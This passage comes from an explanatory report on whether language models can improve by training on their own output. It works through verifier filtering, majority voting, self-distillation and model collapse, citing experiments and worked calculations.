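The gap also shrinks as a model learns from it. Song and colleagues repeated the loop with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. In the first round, the two smaller models improved more than their gap could explain, because part of their improvement came from learning to write answers in the format the test required rather than from better reasoning.

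### What filtering does to the data

Filtering can make the training data more accurate than the solver that generated it. Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 24 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so 63% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the solver match that data exactly, its accuracy rises from 30% to 63%.

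The calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The verifier here is wrong one time in five, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The solver starts at odds of 30 to 70 and is right 87% of the time after two rounds. The verifier's mistakes matter little as long as they fall on different answers each time.

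The picture changes if the verifier always accepts the same errors. Imagine that 14 of the solver's 70 wrong answers come from one misconception, such as forgetting to reverse an inequality after multiplying by a negative number. The verifier has the same misconception, so it accepts all 14 and rejects the other 56. It still accepts 20% of wrong answers, and the first round still gives 63%. But now every wrong answer left in the data is one that the verifier accepts, while it continues to reject a fifth of the right ones. The odds are multiplied by 0.8 in each later round, and accuracy falls:

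| Verifier's mistakes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers each time | 30% | 63% | 87% | 96% |
| Always the same wrong answers | 30% | 63% | 58% | 52% |

Measuring the verifier's accuracy at the start would not distinguish these cases. Over enough rounds, the misconception would take over completely. Shared errors are a particular risk in a closed loop because the solver and the verifier have the same parameters. Li and colleagues distinguish more generally between independent errors, which tend to cancel during training, and systematic errors, which add up.

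The calculation also assumes that the solver has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly. A model could instead get 30% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time. A filter would still raise the share of right answers in the training data, but, as in reinforcement learning, the model would learn nothing from the questions it always gets wrong. It could improve on those only if training on the other questions helped. Song and colleagues therefore list variation among a model's answers as a basic condition for self-improvement.

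*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) examines the role of variation in a case simple enough to analyze exactly. The model is a linear formula with slightly wrong coefficients. It makes predictions, adds random noise to them, and learns from those that a verifier accepts as close enough to the truth. With little noise, the verifier mostly accepts predictions that were already accurate, so the model learns little. With more noise, it also accepts some predictions in which the noise happened to cancel the model's error, and these show how to correct it. If the verifier is strict enough relative to the noise, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

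A filter that is too strict can also do harm by leaving too little data. Sheen and Zhou found that when training adjusts only some of the coefficients, making the filter stricter first lowers the error and then raises it. They also derive steady improvement, but their verifier has access to the true answer, so that result applies to loops with an outside check.

### Sharpening and majority voting

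*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation, called "sharpening", for how a model improves in a closed loop. In this account, the model has hidden knowledge, in that it rates good answers highly but does not reliably produce them. Training makes it give the answers it already rates highest. The rating can come from asking the model to judge its answers, from counting votes among its sampled answers, or from the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

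A model can fail to give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability because it writes one token at a time. Suppose its first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer starting with A has a probability of 0.2. After B, there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and misses its most probable answer. Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable one among all possible answers can be extremely hard.

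Sampling gets around this if the top-rated answer is not too rare. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives its top-rated answer. Sampling can find an answer that appears once in 100 attempts, but one that appears once in a billion would take too many samples. They also describe a method that explores more deliberately and can avoid this limit in theory, but only for models with a suitable mathematical structure.

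In one set of experiments, a model wrote 50 answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest probability. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 19% relative to its usual way of answering. The rise was 12% on logic questions and less than 2% on grade-school mathematics. These figures come from the best point during each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

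A model can give a high probability to a poor answer. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so rating answers by probability favours short ones. When Huang and colleagues used this rating to choose among answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to grade-school problems, the model did worse because the chosen answers left out useful reasoning.

Majority voting usually gave larger improvements. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. This method needs no judge, but it works only when answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

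Voting selects a model's most common answer. If a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer will win the vote if the wrong answers are all different, but lose if 35% of attempts make the same mistake. Suppose a model is right in 50% of its attempts on 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, it is right in 20% of its attempts but gives one particular wrong answer in 40%. A single attempt at each question gets 38 right on average, and a vote over many attempts gets 60. Training the model on the winning answers could therefore raise its score from 38% to 60%.

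A second round would add nothing, because the model now gives the winning answer every time. The model would also have lost the right answers it used to give occasionally on the other 40 questions. Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated the loop. The share of questions solved rose from round to round when the model had a few attempts per question, but fell when it had many.

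### Amplify, then distil

Filtering and voting use extra computation to get better answers than the model would give in a single attempt. Training then teaches the model to give such answers directly, so the teacher is the same model with more running time. Researchers call the first step amplification and the second distillation.

In Lee and Liang's *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), models received questions without answers and wrote eight solutions to each. Each model then tested its own solutions in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question, looked for factual or logical errors, and judged whether the solution was correct. It ran every test five times and kept only solutions that passed each time. Writing and checking eight solutions takes up to 168 calls to the model per question.

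The table shows the percentage of problems that two Qwen3 models answered correctly on AIME 2026 and on HMMT, another American mathematics competition. "Amplified" means the model used the whole procedure during the test.

| Model and test | One call | Amplified, up to 168 calls | After training, one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 59.3 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT | 39.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
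| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 62.0 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 42.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

In three of the four cases, training gave the model the full benefit of the slow procedure. The quality of the checking also mattered. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 4.9 points on the two tests when it only judged each solution correct or incorrect, and by 8.4 points with the full procedure.

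These results also qualify Song and colleagues' finding that small models cannot improve themselves. A 4-billion-parameter model from 2025 can evidently check its own mathematics well enough to learn from it. Part of that skill may have come from larger models, since Alibaba used distillation to train its small Qwen3 models. The experiment therefore does not show what a small model could do without ever having had a teacher.

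Lee and Liang ran a single round. The cycle can continue if extra running time still improves the newly trained model, because the model can then produce better data for the next round. The voting example stops after one round because a second vote returns the same answers. AlphaZero ran many more rounds. It searched through many possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. A better network made the next search stronger, and the rules of the game determined the winner independently of the network.

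Self-distillation, described earlier, gives the teaching copy extra information, such as a worked solution, instead of more running time. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) repeated two well-known methods of this kind and found weaker reasoning gains than reported. Seeing the solution barely changed what the teaching copy would have written, so the student had little to learn from it.

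### Training on unfiltered answers

The most surprising result comes from Apple, where researchers improved models by training them on their own answers with no check at all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, gave each model about 10,000 programming problems and took one solution to each. They removed only empty answers and one-line fragments, then fine-tuned the model on everything else, right or wrong. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6:

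| Model | Solved in one attempt, before → after | Solved within five attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 |

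The explanation lies in how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one favours the most likely token. A second setting, truncation, discards all but the most likely tokens.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of position in a computer program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as a symbol the syntax requires. At a "fork", several tokens could begin a good solution, such as one that uses a loop or one that uses a function that calls itself. Locks need a low temperature and forks need a high one, but the model uses the same temperature for the whole answer.

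Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.9 and ten wrong ones have 0.01 each. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts the right token's probability to 0.49. But lowering the temperature makes the model explore less at forks. If a fork has three good options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.66 and cuts the last to 0.11. Small errors at locks also accumulate. A program with 200 locks comes out right only 13% of the time if the model has a 99% chance of picking the right token at each lock, but 82% of the time if that chance is 99.9%.

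Apple's method samples the training answers at a raised temperature and with truncation. At a lock, truncation removes most of the wrong tokens, and the model learns to make them even less probable. At a fork, several good options survive, and the high temperature makes their probabilities more equal. After training, the model can explore at forks while making fewer mistakes at locks. Changing the original model's sampling settings cannot achieve this, because any change affects both kinds of position. When the researchers tried many temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

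An extreme experiment supports this account. The researchers raised the temperature to 2 and turned truncation off during data generation, so about 62% of the training answers contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish. The model still improved from 42.4% to 48.1%, as long as truncation was on during evaluation. Correct solutions are therefore unlikely to have been the main source of the improvement.

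So the method is consistent with the information argument. It uses the model's own probabilities to select among tokens instead of answers, and brings out ability that the usual settings had hidden. The researchers explored settings on the same benchmark they report, which may exaggerate the gains. But Qwen3-30B-Instruct also improved on an older set of LiveCodeBench problems, from 45.8% to 54.3%.

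Other experiments with unfiltered code have been less successful. When Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered programs, its scores fell on two versions of LiveCodeBench, while training on filtered programs improved the model. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and according to Apple's explanation, a low temperature should do less to keep several options open at forks. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) also reports gains in code self-distillation only from data that passed its strict launch test.

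In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own unfiltered output for five rounds. With ordinary sampling, its success rate on simple programming tasks rose from 37.9% to 41.3%, though its correct programs became less varied. With settings based on Apple's, the rate fell by 1.85 points. This is a weak test of Apple's method because the training used only 291 problems, compared with Apple's 10,000. Still, it suggests that settings that help one model can harm another.

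## Does repeated training on its own output make a model collapse?

Most of the gains described so far came from a single round of training. A capped developer would need many rounds, and repeatedly training a model on its own output can cause model collapse. In experiments, collapse occurs reliably under some conditions and hardly at all under others, so the risk to a capped developer depends on which conditions it would face.

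### The original experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the warning to a wide audience with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They asked what would happen to future language models once earlier models had written much of the web. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new training set of the same size, which they used to train the next generation. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the whole experiment five times.

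Their measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Roughly, a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers trained later generations on generated text alone, performance worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the real articles into every generation's training set, it worsened only slightly. (They also trained these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

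Even without real data, the later models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. The text they wrote looks worse than you would expect from those figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Many outputs repeated themselves like this, but repetition did not cause the decline, since perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised it.

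More and more of the output was text to which the first model gave a high probability, but the output also began to include some text that the first model would almost never have written.

Several features of the experiment made collapse likely. The model was tiny, nobody checked its output, and the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. Beam search leaves out unusual text in every round, regardless of what happens in training. But each generation of the model wrote continuations of passages from the real articles, so human text still had some influence on the models trained without real data.

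### Why refitting loses variety

A bell curve shows the mechanism without a neural network. Here the model is two numbers, a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We draw n values from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new curve to them, discard them, and draw the next n values from the fitted curve.

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the drawn values most probable. It uses the values' own mean, m, and their average squared distance from m. This distance comes out a little too small on average, because m lies in the middle of these particular values and μ usually does not. For any set of values:

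average of (x − μ)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − μ)²

Over many draws, the left side averages σ² and the last term averages σ²/n. The fitted variance therefore averages (1 − 1/n) × σ², and after t rounds:

average variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × σ²

With n = 100, about 90% of the original variance remains after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. The curve's mean also drifts. After 100 rounds, its average squared distance from the original mean is about 63% of σ², the same amount as the variance lost.

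Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance removes the average shrinkage. Shumailov and colleagues use this version in their theorem and prove that the variance still eventually goes to zero. This happens because random changes multiply, so a variance that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends at 96% of its starting value. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of the variance after 100 rounds. The average stays at 100% because the curve becomes much wider in a few runs.

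Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a phrase that occurs in one sentence out of 100, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If each new model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, a lost phrase cannot come back, and after enough rounds only one sentence is left. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

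A real neural network gives some probability to text it has never seen, so a rare phrase can return. But the same imprecision also leads the network to write things no person would, which is consistent with the strange text in the later generations. These errors come from the network's limited size and imperfect training, so larger samples do not remove them.

Sampling error does little harm when samples are large and rounds are few. With n = 10,000, the bell curve keeps 99% of its variance after 100 rounds. But a large sample protects only the common cases. A phrase that occurs once in ten million sentences can easily be missing from a sample of ten million.

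### Replacing old data or keeping it

Both the bell curve example and the harsher version of the Wikipedia experiment replace the training data in every round. Developers can keep the old data instead, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this makes a large difference.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of several inputs. The first model learns its weights from real examples. It then generates new answers with some random noise, the next model learns from those, and so on. If E₁ is the first model's error, the error after t rounds is:

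replacing the data: E₁ × t

keeping all the data: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

Dohmatob and colleagues derived the first formula in earlier work. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. After ten rounds, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 10, while keeping all the data has multiplied it by 1.55. This is because the examples from round t make up only 1/t of the accumulated data, so their noise shifts the weights by only 1/t as much, and the error depends on the square of that shift.

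The formulas assume that the true relationship is linear, that every round adds the same number of examples with the same inputs and fresh noise, and that nobody filters the data. Under these assumptions, the error still rises above E₁ even when old data is kept, so the first model, which learned only from real data, remains the best of the series.

The same contrast holds for the bell curve. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect of fitting each new curve to all the values drawn so far. With 100 values per round, the average variance never falls below about 98% of the original. If each curve is instead fitted only to the latest round's values, the average variance falls to 37% after 100 rounds and continues towards zero.

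Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round they trained a new model from scratch. Models of every size got worse when generated text replaced the original stories, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the originals were kept. To check whether the larger training set explained this difference, they also gave the models without original stories a growing training set. These models still got worse, but more slowly. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours probable text, sped up the decline when generated text replaced the stories. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the collapse in the *Nature* experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the test shows how well small models preserve a stronger model's text.

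Keeping everything has a cost that matters under a compute cap. By the tenth round the training set is ten times as large, and one pass over it takes ten times the computation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which they kept all the data but trained each new model on a random sample of fixed size. They compared the three approaches in five settings, including the fine-tuning and pretraining of language models:

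| What each new model trains on | Error over many rounds | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | Usually grows without limit | Constant |
| All real and synthetic data so far | Stays close to the first model's | Grows every round |
| A fixed-size sample of all the data so far | Rises slowly, usually to a plateau | Constant |

The fine-tuning experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and about 12,500 real examples of instructions and answers. Replacement caused collapse at all three sizes, and accumulation avoided it. These models are 16 to more than 200 times the size of OPT-125m, so size alone does not seem to prevent collapse under replacement.

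The share of real data in these fixed-size samples shrinks every round and averages about 1% after 100 rounds. The experiment is pessimistic in this respect because it adds no new human data and doesn't remove bad text.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested unfiltered synthetic data in a single round. Adding about 1,024 synthetic examples improved the smallest Gemma model when it had 1,024 real examples or fewer. When it had more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. Some training sets of only real examples even beat mixed sets with ten times as many real examples. A developer with plenty of human data may therefore gain more by leaving out poor synthetic data than by collecting more human text.

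### Pretraining on synthetic text

A theoretical result called "strong model collapse" holds that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse (Dohmatob and colleagues, summarised in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). Dohmatob and colleagues' theory concerns regression, and their language experiment used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. They expected that larger models might reduce the effect but not remove it.

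The result conflicts less with the earlier ones than it seems to, because "collapse" has several meanings. Kazdan and colleagues point out that some researchers use it for any worsening in how performance improves with more data. Suppose a model simply averages its training examples, and 1% of them come from a source whose values are too high by b. The average is then too high by 0.01b, and adding more data in the same proportions doesn't remove this error. Using only human data would avoid it. But a small permanent error is very different from one that grows every round, and it matters only once a developer has enough data to make the other errors even smaller.

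Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested synthetic data at a more realistic scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote two main types of synthetic text. It rephrased existing web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers, and it wrote new textbook-style chapters from keywords or outlines.

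Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, but a mix of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same validation loss (error on unseen text) five to ten times faster when the training set was large. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than web text. Mixing in one third textbook-style text helped after about 20 billion tokens, but mixing in two thirds remained worse than using web text alone.

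When the researchers tested the proportions in finer steps, the best share of clearly rewritten text was about 30% at every scale. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs. High shares of synthetic text also hurt larger models more when the amount of data stayed fixed, so these proportions may not carry over to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

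The difference between the two types fits the information argument. A rewritten page keeps much of what a person put into it, while a textbook chapter written from a few keywords comes almost entirely from the generating model's parameters. The gains from rewriting may also be partly due to the poor quality of the web pages it was compared with, which the researchers did not filter.

Most of the models trained on this text were smaller than Mistral-7B, so the study involves a stronger teacher and does not test self-training. A second experiment is more encouraging for developers under a compute cap. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite web pages to train a 1-billion-parameter student. The 8-billion-parameter model was a better rewriter than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one and was worse for clear rewriting. A developer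 could train an 8-billion-parameter model even under MIRI's compute ceiling. All these experiments covered a single round, so they don't show what happens when the student rewrites the next model's data.

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studied several rounds of self-training. It used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training data is public. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens of free text, either with no prompt or after a short passage from its pretraining data, and then continued pretraining on what it had written. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

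| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 64-token passage | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 64-token passage | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

Perplexity on the original training data also rose over the three rounds, from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to just over 10 for the larger one. To check the training procedure, the researchers trained both models on a billion tokens of OLMo-2's second-stage pretraining data. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3, so the synthetic text seems to have caused the decline.

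They also tried keeping only a third of the text, selected by the probability the model assigned to it. The best of these filters kept the average score at its starting level. When GPT-4o compared samples of the smaller model's unprompted text with the original training data, it preferred the original in 86% of cases after one round and 98% after three.

Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between drops in the variety of the text and drops in scores. This fits the bell-curve calculation, since three rounds with very large samples should lose little variety through sampling. It seems more likely that scores fell because poor text accumulated. The decline was small, about one to two points after three rounds, but there was no sign that it was about to stop.

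Apple's researchers, by contrast, improved models with one round of training on unfiltered code, but their models were solving programming problems they were given, while the OLMo-2 models mostly wrote whatever came next. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement probably depends on people adding intelligence from outside the model, but their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that a model gains nothing from training on text it generates without a set task. They did not test whether a model could improve by solving problems and judging its own solutions.

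### What a verifier changes

Selecting text by its probability is a weak filter. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a verifier that has some information about the right answer. In the paper's mathematical model, the verifier accepts an example only if it falls within a range. The range includes the truth, but the truth may not be at the middle, which the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center".

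Their simplest case is again a bell curve. Suppose that the true mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, and that the verifier accepts values between 9.2 and 11.2, so that its knowledge center is 10.2. A model with an estimate of 9.7 generates a very large number of values around 9.7. The verifier rejects more of the low values than of the high ones, so the accepted values average 10.06, and this becomes the model's next estimate. Here is the same calculation over four rounds for two different starting points:

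| Starting estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.70 | 10.06 | 10.16 | 10.19 | 10.20 |
| 10.70 | 10.34 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.20 |

The model that starts at 10.70 improves quickly, then stops improving at an error of 0.20. The one that starts at 9.70 comes within 0.06 of the true value in the first round, then moves away from it. A developer who looked only at the first round would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

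Yi and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in linear regression. Apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the distance between the model and the knowledge center by at least a fixed proportion. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise also disappears and the model converges to the center. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to the same point faster. Without a verifier, training does not move the model in any consistent direction, so keeping or adding data can limit the damage but cannot produce lasting improvement.

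They also calculate when a single round helps. With a very large number of accepted examples, the result is roughly:

new squared error ≈ b² + v² × old squared error

Here b is the shift caused by the verifier's bias, and v is the share of the variance left after filtering, which is always below 1. If the verifier accepts everything within one standard deviation of the truth, b is zero and v is 0.29, so one round removes more than 90% of the squared error. If the verifier is biased, the b² term is the same regardless of how good the model already is. Filtering with the same verifier can therefore improve a poor model and make a good one worse.

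A verifier that rejects errors in only one direction has no knowledge center, and Yi and colleagues show that the model then drifts without limit. If the verifier rejects only values that are too high, the estimate keeps falling. If a judge marked down short answers but never long ones, answers might similarly keep getting longer.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They trained an image generator on only 500 images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a second network, the verifier, on up to 60,000 real digits to tell real images from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images that the verifier scored as most realistic.

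With the strongest verifier, the images improved quickly and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining made them much worse. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse.

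Two further results closely match the theory. When the generator itself started with all 60,000 digits, the verifier had no information beyond what was already in the generator's training data. Filtering then no longer improved the generator, though it still prevented the severe decline that occurred without a filter. The models that started with 500 digits improved for about 10 to 15 rounds on a different measure, how well the generator could account for real images, and then got worse even as their images kept getting sharper. The verifier selected for realistic appearance and could not preserve variety. Whether a loop appears to have leveled off or begun to decline can therefore depend on what its developers measure.

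The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles. Yi and colleagues first fine-tuned it on an eighth of the human-written summaries. In each round, the model then summarised all the training articles, and they kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human versions. Over 15 rounds, the scores rose and then levelled off. This check supplied a lot of outside information, because the verifier compared the model's summaries with human ones.

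Without the filter, the scores stayed near their starting point for all 15 rounds, even though new data replaced the old training data each time. Replacing the data evidently does not always cause visible damage on a narrow task.

The theorem assumes that the verifier stays the same. In a closed loop the verifier changes with training, so the theorem does not guarantee even a temporary improvement there.

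### What a capped developer would face

Human text remains available under a compute cap, so developers don't have to train each model only on the previous model's output. But they can't keep enlarging the training set every round, because training on all of it would eventually take more computation than the cap allows. A series of capped models, each pretrained from scratch, would therefore resemble the models Kazdan and colleagues trained on fixed-size samples. Developers would have an advantage over that experiment, because they could choose how much human text to put in each sample instead of letting its share shrink.

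The danger of model collapse in pretraining is greater under Aguirre's compute cap than under MIRI's, because developers would want more synthetic text. Under MIRI's cap, a model with 8 billion parameters could train on fewer tokens than Qwen3 did, and human text could probably supply most of them. Under Aguirre's looser cap, even a model with a trillion parameters could train on nearly 170 trillion tokens. To reach that number, developers would have to reuse the same human text several times or go well beyond the 30% share of synthetic text that worked best for Kang and colleagues.

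Post-training loops come closer to replacing old data with new, because the newest model writes the answers for each round and developers have a reason to drop older answers, which are usually worse. Keeping older answers that passed the checks and adding some human-written ones should take few extra resources, because these training sets are small. Post-training can also reduce variety in other ways. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers, and a model that writes practice problems can produce trivial ones. Keeping old data may not prevent this.

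A developer's model could collapse because of how other developers train theirs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) analyses groups of models that keep learning from one another's unfiltered output. In this analysis, a source is stable if it never changes, such as an archive of human text or a model that is no longer trained. A model avoids collapse only if it and every model whose output reaches it receive information from a stable source, directly or through other models. Otherwise, the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit.

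So a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, as long as that text comes from a stable source. A model that gets most of its data from people still collapses if it also learns from a loop with no stable source in every round. The proof covers linear regression and similar statistical methods. It assumes that each source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the data over unlimited rounds, so the effect could be slight over the few rounds a developer would run.

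The old, frozen models that MIRI's treaty would leave in circulation count as stable sources under this definition. Their mistakes would stay in the data but would not grow from round to round. Web text of unknown origin is less predictable. Archives from before language models became widespread avoid the problem but contain nothing about later events.

A capped developer could probably prevent serious collapse by keeping human text in the training mixture and taking some care about sources, but that alone would not make the models better. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, no later model beats the first, and in Yi and colleagues' theorem, lasting gains come only from the verifier. The models are therefore more likely to plateau than to collapse, at a level that depends on how much information the verifier has and the direction of its errors.

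## How far can a model improve when it is the only judge of its work?

Yi and colleagues' theorem does not cover closed loops, so the best evidence on how far they can go comes from experiments.

Models have judged their own work since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles written by people, then later uses the same principles to choose the better of two answers. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced self-rewarding language models, in which one model wrote answers, scored them and trained on its own preferences over several rounds. Meta reported the same year, however, that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own output did not help until the developers added an outside check by running the code it wrote. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang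 and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, likewise found that self-training works where something can check the answers and degrades otherwise.

### A controlled test with logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model loses by judging its own work. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight. His statement would then be true, making Ann a knight too, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

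The same model acted as solver and verifier, with different instructions for each role, in what the paper calls a generator-verifier game. It wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. Because single judgements were unreliable, the researchers used thresholded voting. At a threshold of 0.6, an answer counted as good if the model judged it correct at least 60% of the time, and as bad if the model judged it incorrect at least that often. The researchers discarded the answers in between and used the rest for preference tuning. In the basic loop, the model trained only on puzzles with two or three people, but the test puzzles had up to eight.

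The researchers also extended the basic loop in three ways. In one version, the verifier explained what was wrong and the solver revised its answer. Another repeated the basic loop for three rounds, and the last added a second stage with puzzles involving four or five people. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, solved after each kind of training.

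| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own judgements, one round | 70.9 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own judgements with revision, one round | 75.8 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Own judgements, three rounds | 75.2 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own judgements, easy then harder puzzles | 76.2 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True answers, one round | 78.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| True answers, easy then harder puzzles | 84.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

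Qi and colleagues compare all the closed loops with the 53.3% in the last row, but that model had two stages of training. The fair comparison for one-round loops is 46.6%. With matched comparisons, the basic loop achieved about three fifths of the gain from true answers, both with one round and with two stages.

Repeating the loop added little. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.3% in the second round and 44.1% in the third, and these are the best results from four thresholds. At the other three thresholds, the third round ended between 40.4% and 42.6%, lower than it began. When the researchers used true answers in the second round instead, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 53.2%. The model could still learn a lot from the same easy puzzles, so the quality of its judgements was holding it back.

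Those judgements were poor at first. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the verifier accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. By the odds rule for filtering, that would multiply the odds of a right answer by only about 1.2. After one round of training, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which would multiply the odds by 3.4. The second round helped much less than the first, probably because the solver and the verifier shared many of the remaining errors, which judging an answer 16 times does not remove.

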